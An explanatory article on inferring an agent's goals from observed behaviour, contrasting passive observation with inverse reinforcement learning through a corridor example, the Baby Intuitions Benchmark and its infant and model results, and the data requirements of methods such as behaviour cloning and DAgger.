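# Inferring an agent's goals from passive observation and by inverse reinforcement learning: what each requires and assumes

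## The task: working out what an agent wants from what it does

Goal inference is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a program, and the record can be anything from a GPS log to a video of shapes moving on a screen. Psychologists study how people solve this problem, economists solve versions of it to estimate what consumers prefer, and computer scientists write programs to solve it. The best-known version in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour.

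Every version of the task has an observer, which may be a person or a program, that tries to infer the goal of an observed agent. Much of the literature calls the observed agent the "expert" or the "demonstrator". Those names can mislead, because the agent may not be good at what it does. In passive observation, the observer has only recordings of the agent's behavior. Other observers can also simulate the environment in which the agent acted, test a candidate explanation there, or ask for more demonstrations.

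### A corridor with seven cells

Seven cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 6. A red object sits in cell 0 and a blue one in cell 6. An agent starts in cell 3, halfway between them, and can step left or right. Each step reduces its total reward by 1, and the run ends when it reaches an object.

The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Here the state is just the number of the agent's cell, because the objects don't move. If someone could swap them between runs, the state would have to include their positions too. An action is a choice available to the agent in a state, in this case left or right. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. Here, stepping right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4. On a slippery floor it might do so only nine times in ten, so the general notation is a probability, $T(s' \mid s, a)$,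 which is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin in every cell". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. An agent that starts in cell 3 and always goes right produces this trajectory: right from 3, right from 4, right from 5, end in 6. The trajectory doesn't show what the policy prescribes in cells 1 and 2, because the agent never visited them.

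A reward function assigns a number to each state or step, and researchers usually assume that the agent seeks the largest total. Here the function includes −1 for each step. Suppose the blue object is worth 10 to the agent and the red one 8. Going right from cell 3 then earns 10 − 3 = 7, and going left earns 8 − 3 = 5. A coin-tossing agent is equally likely to end at either object, which is worth 9 on average, but it takes nine steps on average to get there, so its expected total is 9 − 9 = 0.

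States, actions, dynamics and a reward function, together with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent came to be there. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ is the expected discounted total:

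$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The average is over any randomness in the policy and the dynamics. The corridor example doesn't need discounting, so the totals of 7, 5 and 0 above use $\gamma = 1$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average from any state.

### Four problems on the same corridor

In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner is given rewards and learns behaviour from them. It acts, records the state, action, reward and next state, and gradually arrives at a policy that earns as much reward as possible. A learner that started in the corridor without knowing the layout would run into both objects several times, then settle on going right from cell 3.

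Imitation learning doesn't use rewards. It learns a policy from pairs of states and actions so that it does what the observed agent did. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of copying does not require assuming that the observed actions were optimal.

IRL takes the same behaviour as input, either as trajectories or as a complete policy, and returns a reward function. In Arora and Doshi's formal statement, the task is to find the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories, given an MDP with its reward function missing. Given the walk from cell 3 to cell 6, an IRL program might return "blue 10, red 8" or many other pairs of numbers.

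Observational goal inference uses only recordings of an agent's behaviour to judge where that particular agent will go next, which object it is after, or whether a new run is consistent with earlier ones. The observer need not be able to carry out the behaviour itself, and *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one difference between its approach and imitation learning. Another difference is that the observed agent may know less about its surroundings than the observer does. An agent that can see only one cell ahead might walk towards red because it does not know where blue is.

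### Three kinds of answer

Say the observer has watched the agent walk from cell 3 to cell 6 ten times. What does it want?

The most modest answer is a prediction of the agent's next action, such as that it will go right in cell 3. This is often enough. In Arora and Doshi's running example, a driver merging into a congested motorway mainly needs to know at that moment whether the car alongside will brake. But ten identical walks fit an agent that likes the right-hand end of corridors just as well as one that likes blue, so we couldn't use this prediction to work out which way the agent would turn if the two objects were swapped.

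A named goal does better here. A goal is an outcome that the agent tries to reach, so from "it wants the blue object" we can predict that the agent will go left after the swap. But the label leaves out trade-offs, such as whether the agent would still walk to blue if red were one step away.

To predict what an agent will do from a different starting point, the observer needs a reward function. Suppose two agents both value blue at 10, but one values red at 8 and the other values it at 2. From cell 3 both go right, so an observer would label both as seeking blue. From cell 1, the agent that values red at 8 gets 8 − 1 = 7 by going left and 10 − 5 = 5 by going right, so it goes left to red. The agent that values red at 2 gets 1 by going left and 5 by going right, so it goes right to blue. The reward function therefore carries information about behaviour elsewhere that the goal label lacks. However,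 if both agents always take their best option, no number of recordings from cell 3 would be enough to tell them apart.

Economists have practical reasons to predict behaviour under conditions they have not observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate has varied so little, past sales are a poor guide to what buyers would do if it were low. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the car market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

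Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, makes a similar argument about machines in general. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others.) In Cuzzolin's view, programs that only extrapolate trajectories cannot explain why someone acts, and a model of people's reasons should handle rare situations better. Cuzzolin also asks how such a model could apply to situations no one has observed if it is built from observation.

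In the corridor, predicting "left from cell 1" from "right from cell 3" requires assuming that the agent adds up rewards and step penalties and picks the larger total. If the agent instead always turns right out of habit, the inferred reward function produces a confident but wrong forecast for cell 1.

Rabinowitz and colleagues judge a model of an agent by how useful it is for prediction and planning, noting that people understand one another with hardly any reference to what goes on inside each other's brains. By that standard, the values 10 and 8 are a compact summary of the agent's choices and need not exist anywhere inside it. An observer who wants to know what drives an animal will probably want more than such a summary.

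### Where the inverse problem came from

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, shows that there are many of them, and offers three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms need the agent's entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of trajectories, which Ng and Russell considered the more realistic case.

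The idea predates the name "inverse reinforcement learning". Control theorists have studied "inverse optimal control" since Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964, and in 1987 John Rust extended economists' models of one-off choices to sequences of choices. According to the 2026 survey Rust co-wrote with Rawat, economics and machine learning then arrived at much the same equations from independent starting points.

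Ng and Russell had two motives. One was to explain behaviour. Rawat and Rust quote them as saying that reinforcement learning and related methods could serve as "potential models for human and animal learning". To build such a model, a scientist needs the animal's reward function, which cannot be observed directly. A biologist may know that nectar and flying distance matter to a foraging bee without knowing how the bee weighs one against the other. Lecturers at McGill University (2024) use bee foraging and birdsong as examples of this motive.

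The other motive was to build a capable agent. RL needs a reward function, and writing one by hand is hard. For the merging car, Arora and Doshi try a reward of +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic near the junction and −1 for an action that does the reverse. This misses other aspects of a good merge, such as leaving a safe distance to the car behind. Recordings of competent drivers show all of these aspects. In an early and well-known application, researchers used IRL to recover an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used RL with those preferences to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16 to 24 per cent improvement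 in the quality of its routes.

Ng and Russell favoured inferring the reward function over copying the policy directly, as imitation learning does, because the reward function is a shorter description. In the corridor, a policy needs an entry for each of the five cells where the agent has a choice, while the reward function needs three numbers: the penalty per step and the value of each object. With a thousand cells, the policy would need nearly a thousand entries, but the reward function would still need three. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with a second reason, that rewards transfer better. If someone swaps the objects, a copied policy of "always go right" leads to the wrong one, but the values of blue and red are unchanged, so a learner can compute a new policy from them. This works only if the observer wrote the reward in terms of colours. A reward of "10 for entering cell 6" fits the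 old recordings equally well but fails after the swap, as the copied policy does.

A method can produce a good policy without identifying the agent's reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function, yet whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert when judged by that unknown function. That is enough for an engineer who only needs a good policy. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how much the agent in the corridor cares about red, because values of 8 and 2 both produce the right behaviour from cell 3. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) accordingly treated these as separate tasks, using "reward learning" when the aim is to find the reward itself and "apprenticeship learning" when the aim is a good policy.

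According to the retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, people in the early to mid 2010s expected to use IRL for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. This use combined both motives, since it would require an accurate account of what people want and a machine able to act on it.

### A difference of access

Passive observation and IRL overlap. IRL also starts from observed behaviour, and Arora and Doshi list as an attraction of IRL that an observer can use recorded data to model others without intervening in what they do. Rabinowitz and colleagues write that their observational neural network, ToMnet, is "effectively performing few-shot inverse reinforcement learning" when it infers the goals of simulated agents ("few-shot" means from a handful of examples). They distinguish ToMnet from earlier IRL methods because it learns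 its model of agents from data, while those methods rely on a hand-built model of the agent as a slightly noisy planner.

In practice, the two differ in what the observer can do besides watch. Many IRL algorithms propose a reward function, work out how an agent with that reward would behave, compare the result with the recordings and adjust the proposal. Working out the behavior often requires rollouts, which are new trajectories made by running a policy in the environment or a simulator. An observer with a copy of the corridor can easily propose "blue 8, red 10", run the best policy from cell 3, see it end at red, and discard the proposal because the recorded walks go to blue. An observer who has only the ten recorded walks cannot do this. Those walks never enter cells 0 to 2, so a wall may stand between the agent and the red object. If so, the observer cannot infer from the walks to blue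 which object the agent prefers.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether programs can reason about an agent's goals as infants do. The programs may use only the recordings supplied. Gandhi and colleagues therefore left out traditional RL, imitation learning and IRL, which they said need "substantial privileged information", meaning access or labels that an onlooker would lack, such as an environment to sample from or a visible reward.

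The names of the methods match that distinction only roughly. Rawat and Rust describe IRL estimators that work from recorded transitions without calling a simulator. Gandhi and colleagues excluded traditional imitation learning, but they trained some of their baseline models by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which copies recorded actions and needs no environment.

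## A test that allows observation only

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) so that infants and computer programs could take the same test of goal inference. Its short animations show simple shapes moving around a 10 × 10 grid, seen from above. One shape is the agent, and the others are objects, barriers or tools. None of them has eyes or limbs, so the only clue to the agent's goal is how it moves.

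Infants can't say what they expect, so developmental psychologists use a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant a series of similar events, then an outcome that either fits the series or doesn't, and time how long the infant looks at it. Infants tend to look longer at outcomes that surprise them.

BIB follows the same plan. Each episode opens with eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent behaves consistently, and ends with a test trial that comes in two versions. In the unexpected version, the agent's movement usually looks like its earlier movements but doesn't fit its goal, while in the expected version the movement looks different but fits the goal. An observer who only matches appearances should therefore be surprised by the expected version.

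For a program, prediction error takes the place of looking time. The program takes in the eight familiarisation trials and then predicts the test trial one step at a time. If $e_t$ is its error at step $t$, its surprise at one version of the trial is its error on the step it predicted worst:

$$S = \max_t e_t$$

The program gets the pair right if $S$ is larger for the unexpected version. Its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, so random guessing scores 50 on average. Each task has 1,000 episodes.

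### Five questions about an agent

- Preference: does the agent want a particular object, or does it just go to a particular place?
- Multiple agents: does a preference belong to the agent that showed it? If the familiar agent goes to the object it has always passed over, that should be surprising. If a newcomer does so, it should not.
- Inaccessible goal: what happens when barriers enclose the preferred object? Going to the other object should then be less surprising than it is when both are within reach.
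- Instrumental action: does the observer distinguish means from ends? The agent first fetches a key and puts it in a lock, which removes a green barrier around the object. At test, it should fetch the key only if the barrier is still in the way.
- Efficient action: will an agent that has been walking around a barrier go straight to its object once the barrier has gone? If an agent took the same detours with no barrier there, the observer should have no such expectation of it.

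The preference task is based on a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though they had already seen it reach left many times. They seemed to expect the hand to go for the ball wherever it was.

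In BIB's version, the agent starts from the same cell in all eight familiarisation trials, and the preferred object stays in roughly the same area. The test trial reuses the positions from one of those trials with the two objects swapped. In the expected version of this trial, the agent takes a new path to its preferred object. In the unexpected version, it takes the old path to the other object.

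The corridor gives the same test if the objects are swapped after the agent has walked from cell 3 to blue eight times. An observer who inferred "it wants blue" now predicts a step to the left, and one who inferred "it wants to be in cell 6" predicts a step to the right.

Surprise can be measured as the squared error of a program's prediction, with left coded as −1 and right as +1. A program that gives left a 90 per cent chance predicts −0.8 on average. Its error is 0.04 if the agent goes left to blue and 3.24 if it goes right to red, so it gets the pair right.

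The eight walks fit both goals, so the observer must already assume that agents care more about objects than places. A program without this assumption will have to learn it from something other than the walks.

### Why standard methods were left out

Gandhi and colleagues left out traditional imitation learning, IRL and RL for three reasons. These methods need an environment to sample from, RL also needs a visible reward, and the methods often model one agent at a time, whereas in BIB the same model must judge a different agent in each episode. Meta-learning versions of IRL ease the last problem, but they still need to sample the environment.

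Gandhi and colleagues defended the restriction to recordings by arguing that infants can make sense of an agent with little or no chance to interact with its surroundings. That is a good reason to design the test this way, but it doesn't show that a reward can't be inferred from recordings. The grid's dynamics are deterministic, and each video comes with a file listing the position of everything in every frame, so someone who knows the rules could write a simulator by hand. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built the rules of the grid into a Bayesian model that scored at least 94.9 on every part of the benchmark. An observer who already knows the dynamics is therefore in a much better position than one who has only video.

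### The background episodes and the baseline models

Infants arrive at a laboratory with months of experience. BIB gives programs a partial substitute, 28,000 background episodes for training. In 10,000 of them, an agent walks to a single object. In another 10,000, it consistently chooses the same one of two objects that are right beside it. A further 4,000 have one object and a second agent that replaces the first partway through, and in the last 4,000 the agent uses a key to free itself from a green barrier. All of these episodes end in the expected way, so the training set contains no violations.

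Each background task leaves out something the test requires. To pass the preference test, for instance, a program must combine what it learned about walking from the first set with what it learned about choosing from the second.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three main baselines with designs adapted from ToMnet. Each one condenses the familiarisation trials into a short list of numbers that describes the agent, and combines it with the current frame of the test trial to make a prediction. Two of them, BC-MLP and BC-RNN, use behaviour cloning and predict the agent's next move. BC-MLP processes moments from the familiarisation trials separately, while BC-RNN processes them in order. The third, Video-RNN, predicts the whole next frame of the video.

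They also tried offline RL, which learns a policy from fixed recordings that include rewards. BIB has no rewards, so they created some based on the agent's distance to its goal, with a flat penalty of −100 when the goal was 20 or more units away. Calculating these rewards requires knowing which object is the goal, so this baseline received a strong hint that the others did not.

| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Offline RL |
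|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 45.7 |
| Multiple agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 42.8 |
| Efficient: familiar path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 90.3 |
| Efficient: equal time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Efficient: irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 92.4 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
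| Instrumental: barrier blocks object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

Offline RL's score on the inaccessible-goal task comes from an older version of that task, so it isn't comparable with the other scores. Gandhi and colleagues describe offline RL as performing about as well as behaviour cloning, which is true of the preference and multiple-agent tasks but not of the equal-time test. In that test, the efficient and inefficient walks last equally long, and offline RL scored 45.1 while behaviour cloning scored 99.1.

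### The closer-object shortcut

On preference, BC-MLP scored 26.3, well below the 50 expected by chance. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs, the model made the larger error when the agent went to its preferred object in a new place, because it had learned that the agent goes to a particular location rather than a particular object.

BC-RNN and Video-RNN failed in another way, by predicting in about 70 per cent of trials that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of what it had chosen before. Gandhi and colleagues arranged the grids so that the preferred object was not consistently nearer or farther, so this shortcut scores about 50.

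With blue now in cell 0 and red in cell 6, the corridor agent that values blue at 10 and red at 2 walks to blue whether it starts in cell 2 or cell 4. The shortcut correctly predicts that it will go to blue from cell 2, but wrongly predicts that it will go to red from cell 4.

Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the short distances in the training episodes are part of the cause. In training episodes with two objects, both are next to the agent and the trials are short, so the networks may not have learned to infer a preference from longer walks. The two-object task is also the only background task in which a model needs the familiarisation trials to predict the test trial. In the other 18,000 episodes, a model can do well without using the agent's history.

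The same tendency explains the scores near 50 on multiple agents, and similar ones explain some of the high scores. The three main baselines predicted the shortest path to an object very well, but the two recurrent networks predicted it almost as confidently for agents that had been taking pointless detours. On instrumental action, a model that always predicts a straight path to the object will do well when there is no barrier and badly when the barrier is in the way. All three main baselines scored above 98 in the first case and between 47 and 63 in the second.

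### Reading a surprise score

Researchers also use surprise scores to test whether video models understand basic physics. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption that if a model's predictions capture physical principles, its surprise scores should be lower for plausible videos than for implausible ones. But a lower score for the plausible video doesn't establish that the model has captured those principles, because the difference can have other causes, as the instrumental scores show. Low test scores are easier to interpret, although they depend partly on how the researchers measure error.

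The score also doesn't measure how sure the program is. In the corridor, a program that gives left a 51 per cent chance has a squared error of 0.96 for a step left to blue and 1.04 for a step right to red. It gets full credit, as does the program that was 90 per cent sure. This matters most when a model should have no expectation, as with a new agent. BIB can check that a model's surprise is lower for the newcomer's choice than for the familiar agent's, but not that the model has no expectation about the newcomer.

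BIB's labels also assume that preference outweighs distance. In the preference task, the expected outcome is always that the agent goes to its preferred object, even if the other one is closer. This holds for an agent that values red at 2, but one that values red at 8 would be indifferent from cell 4, since blue is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and red 8 − 2 = 6. Where the preferred object was also the closer one during familiarisation, the agent's choices could reflect a preference for either that object or short walks.

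The preference task checks for something like a named goal, one of the three kinds of answer an observer might give. It doesn't require a reward function. The agents that value red at 8 and at 2 still behave alike from cell 3 after the swap, so an observer could get every pair right without knowing which of the two it was watching.

### Eleven-month-olds take the test

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed infants BIB animations over Zoom while the infants' caretakers kept their eyes closed. An experimenter who could not see which video was playing recorded when each infant was looking. After the agent reached an object, the last frame stayed on screen until the infant had looked away for two seconds or a minute had passed.

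The first experiment had 26 infants and covered two tasks, preference and efficient action. The second, whose design and analysis the researchers registered in advance, had 58 infants with an average age of 11 months. It split the efficiency questions into two tasks, for a total of six tasks with 47 to 49 infants in each.

Infants looked longer when the agent went to a new object in the old place, in both the first experiment (p = 0.040) and the second (p = 0.049). They also looked longer when a previously efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.016 and p = 0.008). The evidence on preference is not very strong in either experiment, but the two results are consistent with each other and with Woodward's.

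The other four tasks showed no significant difference. Infants looked about equally long whether or not the preferred object was accessible (p = 0.891), and whether the agent fetched an unnecessary key or went straight to its object (p = 0.853). With multiple agents, they looked somewhat longer at the outcome meant to be expected (p = 0.071). Stojnić and colleagues point out that the new agent appeared only in that outcome, so the infants may have looked longer because its shape was new. They also suggest that the infants may have seen the rearranged barriers as a different place, and may not have understood what the key did.

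For agents that had been inefficient from the start, the difference between outcomes was not significant (p = 0.119), but neither was the difference between this task and the one with efficient agents (p = 0.484). Stojnić and colleagues conclude that once the surroundings change, infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has been inefficient. This is plausible given earlier studies, but the evidence here is largely the lack of a significant difference.

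The researchers then retrained the three main baselines and compared their surprise with the infants' looking times, after putting both on a common scale. The typical gap across the six tasks was 0.297 for Video-RNN, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. A dummy model that never registered surprise had a smaller gap, 0.143. This is a poor result for the networks, but the infants showed no clear preference in four of the six tasks, which made them easier for the dummy to match.

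The retraining also suggested another reason why BC-RNN failed on preference. Its error on the background task with two adjacent objects was about ten times BC-MLP's, so in these runs it may not have learned to read preferences even in the easy setting.

Researchers infer what infants expect from the average looking time of a group, while a program's score is a percentage of correct pairs. The two results can't be compared directly, so it would be wrong to say that infants pass BIB and programs fail it. But after eight short videos and no background episodes, the infants did show the expectation about objects that all the original baselines lacked.

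### Later learned models

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained a transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. To save computation, they fed it only the three patches of each frame that had changed most since the previous frame. Little moves in BIB apart from the agent, so this also focused the network's input on the agent. The transformer scored 80.8 on the preference task. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built IRENE, which combines a transformer with a network that represents each scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. IRENE scored 74.9 on the multiple-agents task.

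| Task | Best of the three main baselines | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Multiple agents | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficient: irrational agent | 73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 78.2 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Instrumental: barrier blocks object | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

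These scores are based on the error at the worst step. When Hein and Diepold averaged the error over the whole trial, the preference score rose slightly to 82.1, while the overall score for instrumental action rose from 84.7 to 92.6. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore be due to the choice of error measure.

The transformer's success on preference looks fairly solid. It did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with eight, which makes sense when the agents' preferences never change. In just over half of cases, the patch that most affected its prediction came from the last two frames of the familiarisation trial, when the agent reaches its object.

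Its instrumental scores are less convincing. The network usually predicted that the key would vanish on the agent's first step, even though the agent had not yet picked it up. In the background episodes the key is always right beside the agent, and the network had apparently learned when the key vanishes but not that picking it up makes it vanish.

IRENE had the advantage of reading the files that describe each scene, so it never had to pick out objects from pixels. It scored 48.5 on preference, which is hard to reconcile with Bortoletto and colleagues' conclusion that it can tie preferences to specific agents, since it would first have to tell which object an agent prefers. It may learn preferences only when the objects move around during familiarisation, as they do in the task with multiple agents, or it may be reacting to the new agent for reasons unrelated to preference. When the researchers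 gave the model only the relations between adjacent items, its score on multiple agents rose to 98.2, while its score on the familiar-path test fell to 31.7. Changing the mix of background tasks made almost no difference to its preference score. The researchers could not test IRENE on *AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark validated with human ratings, because the benchmark's makers had released no code.

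Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained another transformer to predict video frames, using BIB's background episodes and twelve new sets. The model substantially outperformed the original baselines on preference and inaccessible goals. It did less well on the paper's eight new tasks, which include predicting where an agent will look for an object that someone moved while the agent was away, and whether an agent will approach another that helped it.

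No one appears to have published BIB scores for a learned model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how current models would score. The method is still in use, though. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) applies a localised form of it to video world models, which predict how a scene will unfold.

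## What data and access each method needs

BIB leaves out several methods because they need more than recordings. Anyone with their own data can tell which methods they could run by comparing what they have with what each method needs.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, compare seven problem settings by whether each supplies the dynamics, a reward and a dataset of behaviour, and they list algorithms for each setting. But an algorithm can need less than its setting supplies. They list behaviour cloning under four of the seven settings. Two of these, imitation learning and IRL, supply a model of the dynamics, which cloning doesn't use. Cloning also doesn't produce a reward function, although it is listed under IRL and offline IRL.

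The table below shows what each method itself uses, and "no" means that the method can do without it. Some of the rows cover methods not yet introduced. In interactive imitation, the learner asks the observed agent what it would do in new situations. Adversarial imitation trains a copy until a second program can't distinguish its behaviour from the agent's. Offline IRL infers a reward from recordings alone. Inverse planning looks for the goal that would lead a planner to behave as the agent did. A trained observer is a network, like BIB's baselines, that has learned from recordings of many agents.

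| Method | States | Actions | Dynamics or simulator | Own rollouts | Questions to the agent | Rewards | Recordings of many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, its own | Yes, or own rollouts | Yes, or the dynamics | No | Yes | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, in the recordings | No |
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
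| Interactive imitation | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial imitation | Yes | Usually | Optional | Yes | No | No | No |
| IRL | Yes | Usually | Yes, or own rollouts | Yes, or the dynamics | No | No | No |
| Offline IRL | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Inverse planning | Yes | Optional | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Trained observer | Yes | Optional | No | No | No | No | Yes |

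A simulator is optional for the two imitation methods that need rollouts, because a robot can run its policy in the real world instead. The table covers only data and access, but IRL and inverse planning also need an assumption about how the agent's goals produce its actions.

### Why reinforcement learning needs visible rewards

RL works out how good each state is from the rewards that follow it. One standard procedure, value iteration, starts with a guess for the value of every state and improves it in rounds. In a deterministic environment like the corridor, the update is

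$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s') \right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Suppose blue is worth 10, each step costs 1 and all the values start at 0. After the first round, cell 5 has a value of 10 − 1 = 9, because one step to the right reaches blue. After the second, cell 4 has a value of 9 − 1 = 8, and after the third, cell 3 has a value of 7. All of these numbers come from $R$. If $R$ were 0 everywhere, every cell would stay at 0 and any policy would be as good as any other.

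Value iteration also needs the dynamics. Other RL methods act and learn from the resulting experience instead, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines as sequences of states, actions and rewards. For example, to estimate the value of cell 3 under some policy, a Monte Carlo method runs the policy many times, adds up the rewards that follow each visit to cell 3 and averages the totals. These methods don't need the dynamics, but their experience has to include rewards.

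The standard framework assumes that the agent always observes its rewards, as *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states. That paper is part of a line of research that relaxes the assumption, so an agent might see its reward only after pressing a button or while it is in an area with sensors. Unobserved rewards are different from sparse rewards. In a maze where the only nonzero reward is at the exit, the agent still sees a reward of zero at every other step, so *Beyond Optimism* (2024) counts sparse rewards as observable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls some problems "hopeless", such as one where the agent never sees any reward.

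An onlooker cannot observe the agent's rewards. A recording of the walk to the blue object contains cells 3, 4, 5 and 6, but not the reward of 10. If the agent is a program, the reward passes between two pieces of software, and if it is an animal, whatever serves as a reward is inside its body. Entering the corridor would not help, because an observer who walks to the blue object learns only what the object is worth to the observer. If a video game shows a score, an onlooker can record it, but the score reveals the player's goal only if the player is trying to score points.

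An observer could also make up a reward and run RL on it, but the resulting policy would be the best one for that reward. Offline RL doesn't require acting, but it still requires rewards, which is why BIB had to create some.

### Behaviour cloning

Imitation learning does without rewards. In behaviour cloning, a program takes recorded pairs of states and actions and adjusts a policy $\pi_\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, usually by minimising the log loss:

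$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Ten walks from cell 3 to blue contain 30 state-action pairs, ten each of "right" in cells 3, 4 and 5. The loss is zero when the policy goes right in those three cells with probability 1. Calculating the loss doesn't require running the policy. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) points out that cloning can imitate an agent without any interaction with the environment. Cloning is the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning, so imitation learning doesn't always need the environment.

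However, cloning needs recordings that cover the states where someone will use the policy. The ten walks contain nothing about cells 1 and 2, so a clone's behaviour there depends on how its network generalises.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how much damage this can do. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, and let $\epsilon$ be the clone's error rate in the states that the agent itself visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost $J$ of running the clone satisfies

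$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{agent}) + T^2\epsilon$$

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, and each mistake costing 1, the bound is 100 mistakes in 100 steps.

That can happen. In a longer corridor, where the agent takes 100 steps to reach blue, a clone might go right everywhere the agent went except in the starting cell. It would be wrong in one cell out of 100, so $\epsilon$ would be 0.01. But its first step would take it left, into cells that no recording covers, and if it kept going left, all 100 of its actions would be wrong. Most cases are less extreme. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which the same values of $T$ and $\epsilon$ lead to about 29 mistakes.

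This compounding of errors matters when someone runs the clone, or when an observer has to forecast the whole path from the first frame. It matters much less to an observer who predicts only the agent's next action and sees its true position before each prediction. Such an observer would make $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average, or 1 in this example, because every prediction starts from a state the agent actually reached. BIB's step-by-step scoring works this way.

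### Interactive imitation: asking the agent

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert and clone a policy from the recordings.
2. Run the cloned policy and note the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

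In the long corridor, the first clone wanders left, the expert labels those cells "right", and the next clone turns back. Training now covers the states the learner reaches, so the expected number of mistakes is only $T\epsilon$, or 1 instead of 100 with the same numbers as before. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own states, which may be more varied than the expert's and may make a low error rate harder to achieve.

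The harm from those mistakes depends on how easily the expert could recover from one. Ross and colleagues bound the extra penalty by $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action adds to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A wrong step in the corridor adds two steps, one out and one back, so $u$ is 2. If the wrong step led into a pit, $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the bound would be quadratic in $T$ again.

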